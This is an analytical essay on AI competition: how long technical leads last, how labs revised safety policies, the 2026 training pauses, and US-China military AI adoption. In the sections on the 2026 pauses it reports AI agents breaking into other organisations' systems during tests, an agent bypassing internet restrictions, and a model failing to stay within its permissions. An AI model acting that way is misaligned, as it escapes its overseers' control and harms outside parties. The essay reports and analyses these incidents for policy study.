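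The acceleration might also fade. Better AI can suggest more experiments, but labs need chips to run them, and easy discoveries may run out. If each doubling of task length took 20% longer than the last, a lead of the same number of months would amount to fewer and fewer doublings. A system that can complete tasks 16 times as long may not be 16 times as useful to an army.

### Whether the acceleration has begun

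AI companies report that their models already do much of their research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that, by its own measure, Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days.

These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figures also measure who does the work rather than how fast research advances. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the same research would take 74% as long, which is about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since Claude might also do useful work that nobody would otherwise have attempted, or smaller, since people have to check the results.

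Epoch's index shows little sign of acceleration up to spring 2026. The best score rose by 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 18 points a year. It then rose by 11 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 16 points a year. As the index has risen steadily, the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled at a steady rate, so a self-sustaining acceleration should appear as larger yearly gains in the index.

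Globaia has since put the record at 174, which would mean a somewhat faster rise of at least 20 points a year since April. One or two unusually strong models could explain the difference, as could revisions to the index, since Epoch recalculates past scores when it adds new tests. The computing power behind AI also grows about fivefold each year, according to Globaia, so the labs still rely on large new investments for their progress. Progress could still be accelerating inside a lab that has not yet released the results.

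### Invention and adoption

A better model gives a country more wealth or military power only when people use it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that putting new technologies to use mattered more in past industrial revolutions than inventing them. The book covers general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which improve work in almost every industry but take decades to spread.

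In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, helped by schools that trained many ordinary engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in several branches of electronics, but computers spread more widely through the American economy. If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead in research will matter much less than how many firms and offices learn to use it.

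It is unclear which country would spread AI faster. Many Americans fear that China will, and that it will win as a result, but Ding has argued elsewhere that China is weaker at adopting new technologies than at inventing them. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, also thinks many American fears are based on what Beijing plans to do rather than what it has achieved.

Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that whether armed forces adopt an innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much they must change to use it. Britain's navy pioneered the aircraft carrier during the First World War, but long used its aircraft mainly to support battleships. The American and Japanese navies went further in building their fleets around carriers and overtook the British. An AI model that is cheap to buy but requires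 new training, careers and chains of command could similarly give the advantage to an army that did not invent it.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli are more confident that a military inventor can stay ahead. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that modern weapons have become so complex that rivals struggle to copy them even with stolen plans. Germany could match Britain's new dreadnought battleships within a few years before the First World War, but China had great difficulty matching the American F-22 fighter despite extensive spying, because making its engines and electronics work together requires experience that stolen files don't provide.

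The three accounts disagree about what makes a lead last. Gilli and Gilli argue that a lead lasts when the technology is hard to make, which favours countries with long experience. Horowitz argues that experience can be a handicap, because an old and successful organisation has more to unlearn. Ding looks at the whole economy and argues that a country can stay ahead even if others copy the technology, as long as its own firms and workers use it more widely.

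An AI model is easier to copy than a fighter jet. Followers match the best models in months, and a thief can use stolen weights without the skills of the people who trained them. An AI-guided air defence system is harder to copy, as the F-22 is, because it also needs radars, missiles, secure networks and crews that have practised together. An army could therefore keep an advantage in such a system long after its country had lost the lead in AI models. That advantage would come from years of building equipment and training crews, and deploying a half-tested model a few months early would add little to it.

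This argument is weaker if AI becomes capable enough to help with its own adoption. Electric motors could not reorganise the factories that used them, but AI systems that could rewrite old software, train staff and design factories might shorten the delays that Ding and Horowitz describe. Some people would still resist change, though, and an army would still have to test whether its new methods worked.

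### Which prizes could last

First place on a capability index and the premium customers pay for the best model look temporary. A large consumer base, military experience with AI and ownership of most of the world's AI chips could last much longer. But these advantages take years to build, so a short delay for safety would rarely decide who gets them.

The clearest exception would be a government or company that used a brief lead to seize political control, because it would not have to stay ahead in research afterwards. Past model releases cannot rule this out, because no lab has yet had a system it could have used to try.

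The best evidence of a lasting lead in research would come from competition among the leading American labs, because their access to chips is more equal. A growing gap with China might only mean that Chinese labs had lost access to chips or the chance to copy American models. If one American lab pulled further ahead with each new model, without spending more than the others, its AI would probably be giving it an advantage the others could not match. A lead longer than GPT-4's 352 days would be an early warning of such an advantage.

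## How AI companies have behaved under competition

A technical lead in AI rarely lasts long, but companies may still cut precautions to win one. Since 2023, the leading developers have published policies that set out which tests and safeguards a dangerous model needs before they train it further or release it. Comparing successive versions of these policies with each other, and with what the companies did, gives some evidence of whether competition makes companies less careful.

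### Promises that depend on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop training if it could not protect a dangerous model well enough. For example, if a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific background to make biological weapons, the company required stronger protection against theft. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that without that protection, "we will pause training". It also promised to withdraw a model already in use if nothing else would make it safe, although the company expected temporary safeguards to make such steps rare.

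Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this with a promise that depends on competitors. The company will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is under control, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

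Anthropic openly explained why it had weakened a written promise. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This explanation is unusually direct evidence that competition can weaken such promises. Anthropic added that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for future pressure and did not claim that a competitor had already forced the change.

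The old promise also had an exception, set out in a footnote. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, it would also have acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Outside that exception, Anthropic had to pause, whereas the rewritten policy lets it continue unless it has a clear lead.

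The leader in Armstrong's model behaves similarly, giving up its lead for the sake of safety but nothing more. Such a rule would seldom apply in today's race, because the lead changes hands so often. It also covers only very capable models. Anthropic's July 2026 definition requires either that its models be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI be roughly doubling the pace of its own progress. By the company's own measure, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research that August, so the rule probably did not affect the company's actions that summer.

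Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' precautions, delaying a model if necessary, when it has strong evidence that all of them have the risk under control. Conditional restraint like this can hold in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the condition is hard to meet. If Anthropic had four relevant competitors and were independently 90% sure that each had the risk under control, it would be only 66% sure that all four did.

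In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and the July version adds that it "would strongly consider pausing". Outsiders cannot check whether a company has strongly considered pausing, so this statement reassures a rival less than a rule with a stated trigger would.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a reason besides competition for Anthropic to rewrite its policy. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. The thresholds had also become hard to judge. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but it conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. The new policy also requires Anthropic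 to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, regardless of what its rivals do.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly allows it to lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay "more protective than the other AI developer".

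In ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are good enough, OpenAI's safety advisers also take into account the danger that other companies' models already pose. For a single release this makes sense, since withholding a model does little good if people can already use an equally dangerous one. But each release then becomes part of the existing danger against which companies judge the next, so a series of small increases could add up to a large one.

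Before 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". It now allows the release of a model with "High" capability if safeguards reduce the risk enough. The earlier limit also applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, so the change is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI described the new requirements as stronger in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), while outside safety experts disagreed about the changes. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and started tracking AI self-improvement as its own category. In August 2026, it announced that it would rewrite its safety rules again.

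Google DeepMind attaches the broadest condition. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends some safeguards to the whole industry, and the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt them too. All three companies therefore expect competition to affect how careful they can be. Their actions when a model is ready show whether it already has.

### Testing time and late documentation

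Companies rarely publish how long they test a model. The Financial Times's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some testers of a model due in April 2025 had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to keep ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested properly for catastrophic risks.

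A company can shorten its testing without giving up any safety if software can do in a day what used to take experts a month. But automation works best for dangers that testers already know how to look for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its rounds of testing from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It argued that the shorter interval had made its staff favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

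In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it required for dangerous models, so that the standard no longer covered theft by employees with advanced access. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that a few employees able to steal it added little to that danger. That may be right, but Anthropic revised the requirement days before having to meet it, so outsiders have reason to wonder whether the upcoming release influenced the revision.

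Some companies have also released models before publishing reports on their safety tests. TechCrunch reported on this in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), and later covered similar cases at OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

| Model | Release | Safety document | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | Google called it an experimental release and said it had tested the model |
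| **OpenAI's GPT-4.1** | 14 April 2025 | No separate document | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| **xAI's Grok 4** | 9 July 2025 | August 2025 | A safety adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities |

A late safety document prevents outsiders from checking a company's tests while people are starting to use the model, though it does not prove that the company skipped them. Competition cannot fully explain these gaps. OpenAI faced the same rivals when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety document and when, two days later, it published one for o3 on the day of that model's release.

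### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training after each company's AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. They did so while their rivals were close, which suggests that neither company always puts speed first.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, attributes the company's slowdown to the incident involving its own agents and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable enough at cyberattacks to reach "Critical", the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports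 that OpenAI also placed extra restrictions on its advanced models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as at release. Test results indicated that Astra might be Critical, so the company's own policy called for part of the August slowdown. This is some of the best evidence that a written policy can slow a company down, though the delay was short. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later, while limiting its most powerful cyber tools to a small group.

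Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cyber evaluations. For several weeks, it also paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks). Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

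In late September, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use includes actions such as browsing the internet. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to an agent that had bypassed its restrictions days before. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

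News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Some of these decisions risked much more than others. A model usually stays at the top of Epoch's index for about seven weeks, so a two-week pause risks little. An open-ended pause or a shelved release could lose a company its position. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra just after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. A company that cared only about staying ahead would have had a strong reason to release it.

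### Calls to slow down together

Some company leaders also began to call for slower development across the industry. In an essay published by OpenAI in early September, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and said he expected AI labs to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". That goes beyond what Anthropic felt it could promise in February, but it leaves open what would make withholding necessary. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he also wanted the labs' voluntary commitments to become mandatory and be enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

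A second OpenAI post suggests that the company was not slowing down. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, and that the company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This need not be hypocritical, because in a coordination game a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still keep to its own timetable until the others slow down.

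Employees of AI companies also called for slower development, in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to only the first of these without waiting for others.

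Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the essay and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down as a whole. None of the three set a limit on speed in his reply.

Evaluators inside the companies could still help with the problem of hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only if they were free to tell competitors or the public how fast a company was moving. If they could report only on whether its models were safe, a rival would learn little about whether the company was keeping to an agreed pace.

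Leading companies have a commercial reason to favour a general slowdown, because it would help them keep their positions. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard is harder to persuade because it would lose its chance to catch up. Zuckerberg's reply fits that pattern, since Meta was trying to catch up. Musk sent a short message of support even though xAI was also behind, which doesn't fit the pattern, but the message required no sacrifice from him.

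On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes its main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It also doesn't limit the speed of AI development, and in Gan's model, labs respond to such an accord by racing somewhat harder.

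Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI, so the companies had little reason to expect a legal limit on speed. A government can even push companies to loosen restrictions, as their disputes with the Pentagon show. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". By then, Google had announced its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first. On 7 October, the accord was eight days old, and it was too early to tell whether it had changed how any company worked.

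### Why the companies slowed down

The pauses show that AI companies sometimes slow down even when a rival is close. Competition may still keep them from slowing down except after visible harm, under public pressure or when their rivals slow down too.

Most of the pauses came after visible harm. When a company's agents break into someone else's systems, the company itself risks lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, whereas most of the harm from a shared catastrophe would fall on others. A company might therefore pause readily over a break-in and still accept a small risk of a much larger disaster.

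The effect of public pressure is harder to separate from the effect of the harm itself. A Senate inquiry into OpenAI began only in September, after the company's first pause. But Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency, had started investigating the labs before OpenAI disclosed its July incident. OpenAI may have slowed down partly to show regulators that they did not need to force it to.

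The evidence that companies waited for their rivals is weaker. OpenAI announced its August pause about two weeks before Anthropic announced one, and it tied the end of its September pause to better safeguards, not to rivals' actions. Companies can evidently take at least short pauses alone. Pausing would be harder for a company that would lose its place among the leaders by doing so, and Anthropic said in February that it could not promise to pause in that situation.

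OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks most like a precaution, because the warning came from internal tests. But the decision followed a summer of incidents, and business customers would not want a model that exceeds its permissions anyway. If tests revealed a danger to the world but none to paying customers, a company's response would show more clearly how much weight it gives to shared risks.

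After the summer's incidents, two leading companies slowed down before any new law or agreement, which is some evidence against Tan's prediction that a survivable accident would change little. It is not a strong test of the prediction, because the investigations had already made it riskier for the companies to carry on, and because Tan's model is about a single deployment that nobody can reverse.

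### The same companies without competitors

To measure the effect of competition, researchers would need to know how careful the same companies would have been without rivals. Hill and Stein could compare biologists who depended heavily on publishing first with others who depended on it less. Researchers can't make a similar comparison among frontier AI companies, because coming last would seriously harm any of them.

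OpenAI's history allows a rough comparison between testing under weaker and stronger competition. OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4, when it had fewer close competitors than it does now, and later sometimes spent days testing a model. But in the same years it automated many of its tests, gained experience and began to release models much more often, some of which added only a little to the previous one. Any of these changes could have shortened testing without competition.

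A better comparison would use many releases. If companies published start and end dates for each round of testing, researchers could see whether tests became shorter when a rival had just released a stronger model, and whether the models with shorter tests caused more problems after release.

A company without competitors would not necessarily be careful. It might still rush to repay its investors or meet an announced deadline, as Soviet engineers rushed to ready the R-16 missile for an anniversary. It could also become complacent, because its customers would have no safer company to switch to.

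### What experts think

Without such measurements, researchers can ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025.

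The study covered 24 risks. One was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between AI developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks.

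On average, the experts considered competitive dynamics as severe as any other risk in the study:

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capabilities** | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| **Competitive dynamics** | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| **Concentration of power** | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

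The experts' estimate for competitive dynamics falls by more than half when they assume practical measures are taken, a larger proportional drop than for the other three. They may have thought that calming a race is easier than containing a dangerous technology. But Saeri and colleagues described the measures only briefly, so each expert could imagine a different set. An expert who imagined the companies agreeing to slow down would have assumed that most of the problem was already solved.

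The 16.6% also doesn't measure how much risk racing adds, because the experts weren't asked to imagine the same five years without a race. The categories overlap, so if a company rushed out a model and criminals used it for a devastating cyberattack, the attack could count under three of the table's headings. A loss of $100 billion would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died, so the 16.6% is weak evidence about the chance of human extinction.

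Saeri and colleagues warn that their panel was made up of specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. In earlier studies, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. Some panellists nominated themselves, 79% came from Europe or North America, and each rated only the risks they knew well, which may be the ones that worry them most. When all the experts could name their three greatest concerns from the whole list of risks, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

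The panel was not fully independent of the theories either, because the study's contributors include The Anh Han, who helped develop the evolutionary model of AI races and the experiments based on it. If an expert rates racing as dangerous because the models predict it, the rating is not new evidence for the models. The ratings also predate the pauses of 2026, when companies stopped training. Repeating the survey could show whether experts now think competition is less dangerous because of the pauses, or whether the incidents that led to the pauses have made them more worried.

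## Military deployment and the rivalry between the United States and China

While OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026, the US armed forces were trying to adopt such companies' models faster. On 9 January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed a strategy for military AI. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued it with memoranda on data and innovation. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for defence contractors, describes the three documents as a single agenda for working at wartime speed.

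Hegseth calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and says "speed wins". He tells his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people want. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the US Navy has since adopted the same trade-off in its strategy.

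Hegseth does not estimate either risk. In the models of races, the best amount of caution depends on the size of the lead, the prize and the possible harm, but he gives the same answer for everything from an office chatbot to software that helps plan air strikes.

### What American leaders want to win

Hegseth describes a race to adopt AI, in which he wants the armed forces to build on their lead over adversaries in "integrating this technology". The published text does not mention AGI or superintelligence, but it has a classified annex.

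The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, says that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. Its policies include lighter regulation, more data centres, exports of American AI to allies and faster adoption by the armed forces. It also calls for research on how to understand and control AI systems. A country could achieve most of the plan's aims without being the first to build superintelligence.

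In a 2024 report quoted by Rendall and colleagues, the commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Action Plan instead leaves the most advanced models to private companies.

The Pentagon's budget also points towards adoption. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, between 1% and 2% of its total request. About 70% of the $13.4 billion was for aircraft.

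The president's language is more extreme. On 20 November 2026, Trump repeated his slogan that whoever wins AI wins, but replaced "AI" with "SI", according to the Epoch Times report *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that the United States was ahead in the "SI race" and had to stay there. SI stands for "super intelligence", but the administration now uses the term for AI in general. Bessent could therefore have meant chips, chatbots and drones rather than systems that far exceed human ability, so his phrase is poor evidence that the government is trying to build such systems.

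Trump said in September that the United States led China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Most recent independent estimates put the gap between the countries' released models at six to nine months. In Armstrong's model, a team that knows it has a comfortable lead uses some of it to improve safety. Trump concluded the opposite, that the leader should neither slow down nor share what it knows.

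Hegseth also writes of an "AI arms race". Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, objected to that term in 2021 because political scientists use it for rivals that build up their forces unusually fast in response to each other, and military spending on AI was too low to fit that definition. AI is also a general-purpose technology, so an army that adopts it is doing much the same as when it adopted computers. Scharre still feared that each side would skimp on testing because it expected the other to do so, and Hegseth's sentence about alignment is close to what he feared.

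### What China is trying to do

China's 2017 national AI plan set a goal for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These are targets for adoption, and the policy sets no date for AGI.

China's armed forces have similar priorities. Their leaders have written for years about "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps to gather information, plan and fight. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that these leaders want AI to speed up decisions so that they can act before an enemy does.

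Purchases give some evidence of how far these plans have gone. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and estimated that the armed forces spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. Many of the contracts were for drones, intelligence analysis and equipment maintenance. The sample would not include secret contracts, and the figures predate today's language models. Later Georgetown research on Chinese military journals found that many writers doubted their forces had the data, networks and trustworthy software that such plans require.

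This evidence is relevant to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the story that China is racing to superintelligence comes almost entirely from actors linked to the United States. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy and technology controls used in the nuclear arms race. Much of the lobbying for a race comes from technology companies, which benefit if fear of China keeps regulation light. Rendall and colleagues compare these companies with earlier groups that had privileged information and a stake in exaggerating a foreign threat, such as the US Air Force during the missile gap.

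There is also evidence of Chinese ambition. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was his company's long-term goal, and DeepSeek has aimed to build AGI since its founding. The government could also have unpublished plans. But Chinese companies still give away many of their best models, and a government that expected to dominate the world by reaching superintelligence first would have good reason to stop them.

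In the DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one contributor describes a Chinese government that is becoming both more worried about AI and more eager to use it. Officials fear that American companies will develop powerful cyber tools and deny them to China, leaving Chinese networks exposed. They also see AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so the contributor expects them to write stricter rules while speeding up deployment.

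Ó hÉigeartaigh is therefore probably right that superintelligence is not a goal of the Chinese state, at least as far as outsiders can see. But China is competing hard in chips, military AI and how widely people use AI.

### What chip exports show about intent

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In December 2025, Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip, though not the company's best, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The two countries were still at an impasse over these sales after their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

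On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the new limits also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The H200 remains the best chip Chinese companies can buy with a licence. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump said that week that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and that he would accept no sales at all, although China would then make its own.

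Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of these controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced. A government convinced that the first country with superintelligence would rule the world would hardly sell its only rival the means to build it. On the IFP estimate of how computing power affects the American lead, doubling China's supply would shorten that lead by a little over three months. That loss would be small in a long commercial contest but could be decisive in a winner-takes-all race. Trump's worry about Chinese chipmaking makes more sense in a commercial contest, where an American company wants to keep its customers.

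The policy is also a compromise. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish, and KJZZ reports that Trump has acknowledged both views. The rules may therefore reflect which side most recently prevailed in the White House more than a settled plan.

Chinese behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. If so, China has accepted slower progress now to gain independence later, which is an odd choice for a state in a short race. But Bessent has an interest in presenting his government's policy as a success, and Chinese companies had less need to buy chips while they could rent them abroad.

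### Language models on military networks

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial language models. The Decoder reports that daily users rose from 80,000 at the launch to 1.5 million in June 2026, half of the three million people who may use it. Staff use it for office work, military planning and combat operations.

Hegseth wants to go further than chatbots. One of the seven projects in his strategy, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents that help manage a battle, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another project, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". He gave each project six months to produce a first demonstration, and officials rank the projects every month by speed and impact.

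He also wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. The leading model on Epoch's index has typically held its place for about seven weeks, so an army that met the deadline would have the best model for less than three weeks. Testing for six months would always leave an army several models behind, but would give it time to find faults.

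A model can still be tested under the deadline. Its developer will have tested it before release, and the Pentagon could build automatic tests that run within days. An older model may also have weaknesses that its successor lacks. But developers test mainly for general use, and they cannot know how a model will behave when it receives a particular army's sensor data and an enemy is trying to deceive it.

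Hegseth requires his staff to remove "blockers" in areas including contracting, hiring, data sharing, and "test and evaluation and certification". A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in a statute, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the Pentagon for now measuring success by how fast it adopts AI rather than how well the AI works. That is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asks for measures of "mission impact". But he orders monthly figures on deployment speed and none on how often the systems fail, so a programme leader whose rank depends on speed has little reason to look for problems.

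Critics underrate the case for rapid deployment when mistakes are easy to notice and do little harm. Hegseth wants soldiers to try new tools in the field and report back within days. If a model summarises supply records badly, thousands of users will soon notice, and they may find faults that laboratory tests would have missed. Field trials reveal much less about rare failures, such as a false warning of attack, which might not occur once in years of exercises.

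The Chinese armed forces are experimenting with language models too. Reuters reported in October 2025 that their procurement notices increasingly mentioned DeepSeek. It also reported that researchers in Xi'an claimed a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours. No outsider has checked how good the assessments were.

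### Targeting and drones

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other data on one screen and suggests possible targets. Georgetown researchers reported in 2024 that about 20 soldiers using it could do the work that took a targeting staff of about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But Bloomberg reported the same year that the software identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow, compared with 84% for soldiers. The software has probably improved since then.

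People are supposed to catch such errors before anyone fires. Suppose an officer checks 20 suggested targets an hour, spending three minutes on each. If one in ten is wrong and the officer catches 80% of the mistakes, 0.4 wrong targets an hour get through. If faster software suggests 180 targets an hour, the officer has only 20 seconds for each and might catch only 20% of the mistakes, so 14.4 wrong targets an hour would get through. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a commander can keep a human in the process and still lose most of the protection. To avoid this, the army would have to hire more reviewers as the software got faster, which would use up much of the saving.

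Drones give armies a different reason to reduce human review. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, so both sides in Ukraine have used drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target the operator has chosen. Jamming alone might lead an army to take the next step and let the drone choose the target, even if the army had no wish to beat a rival to the technology.

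Under a Pentagon directive last revised in 2023, people must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive also requires realistic tests and a senior review of most new autonomous weapons, but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Because the directive is departmental policy and not a statute, the Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive parts of it, although Hegseth does not mention the directive in the strategy. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and accountability, but Frudd reports that neither has passed.

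Both countries want autonomous weapons in large numbers. China displayed combat drones, robotic ground vehicles and large uncrewed submarines at a parade in September 2025, though a parade doesn't show that they work. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. In 2023 the Pentagon had promised to field thousands of autonomous drones and boats within two years, but it fielded only hundreds. This fits the view that the time needed to build weapons and train troops slows a military race far more than software does.

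### A buyer's demands and a supplier's limits

Hegseth's strategy would also limit which lawful military uses AI companies can refuse. He wants models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and he gave his staff until July 2026 to put "any lawful use" clauses into contracts for AI services.

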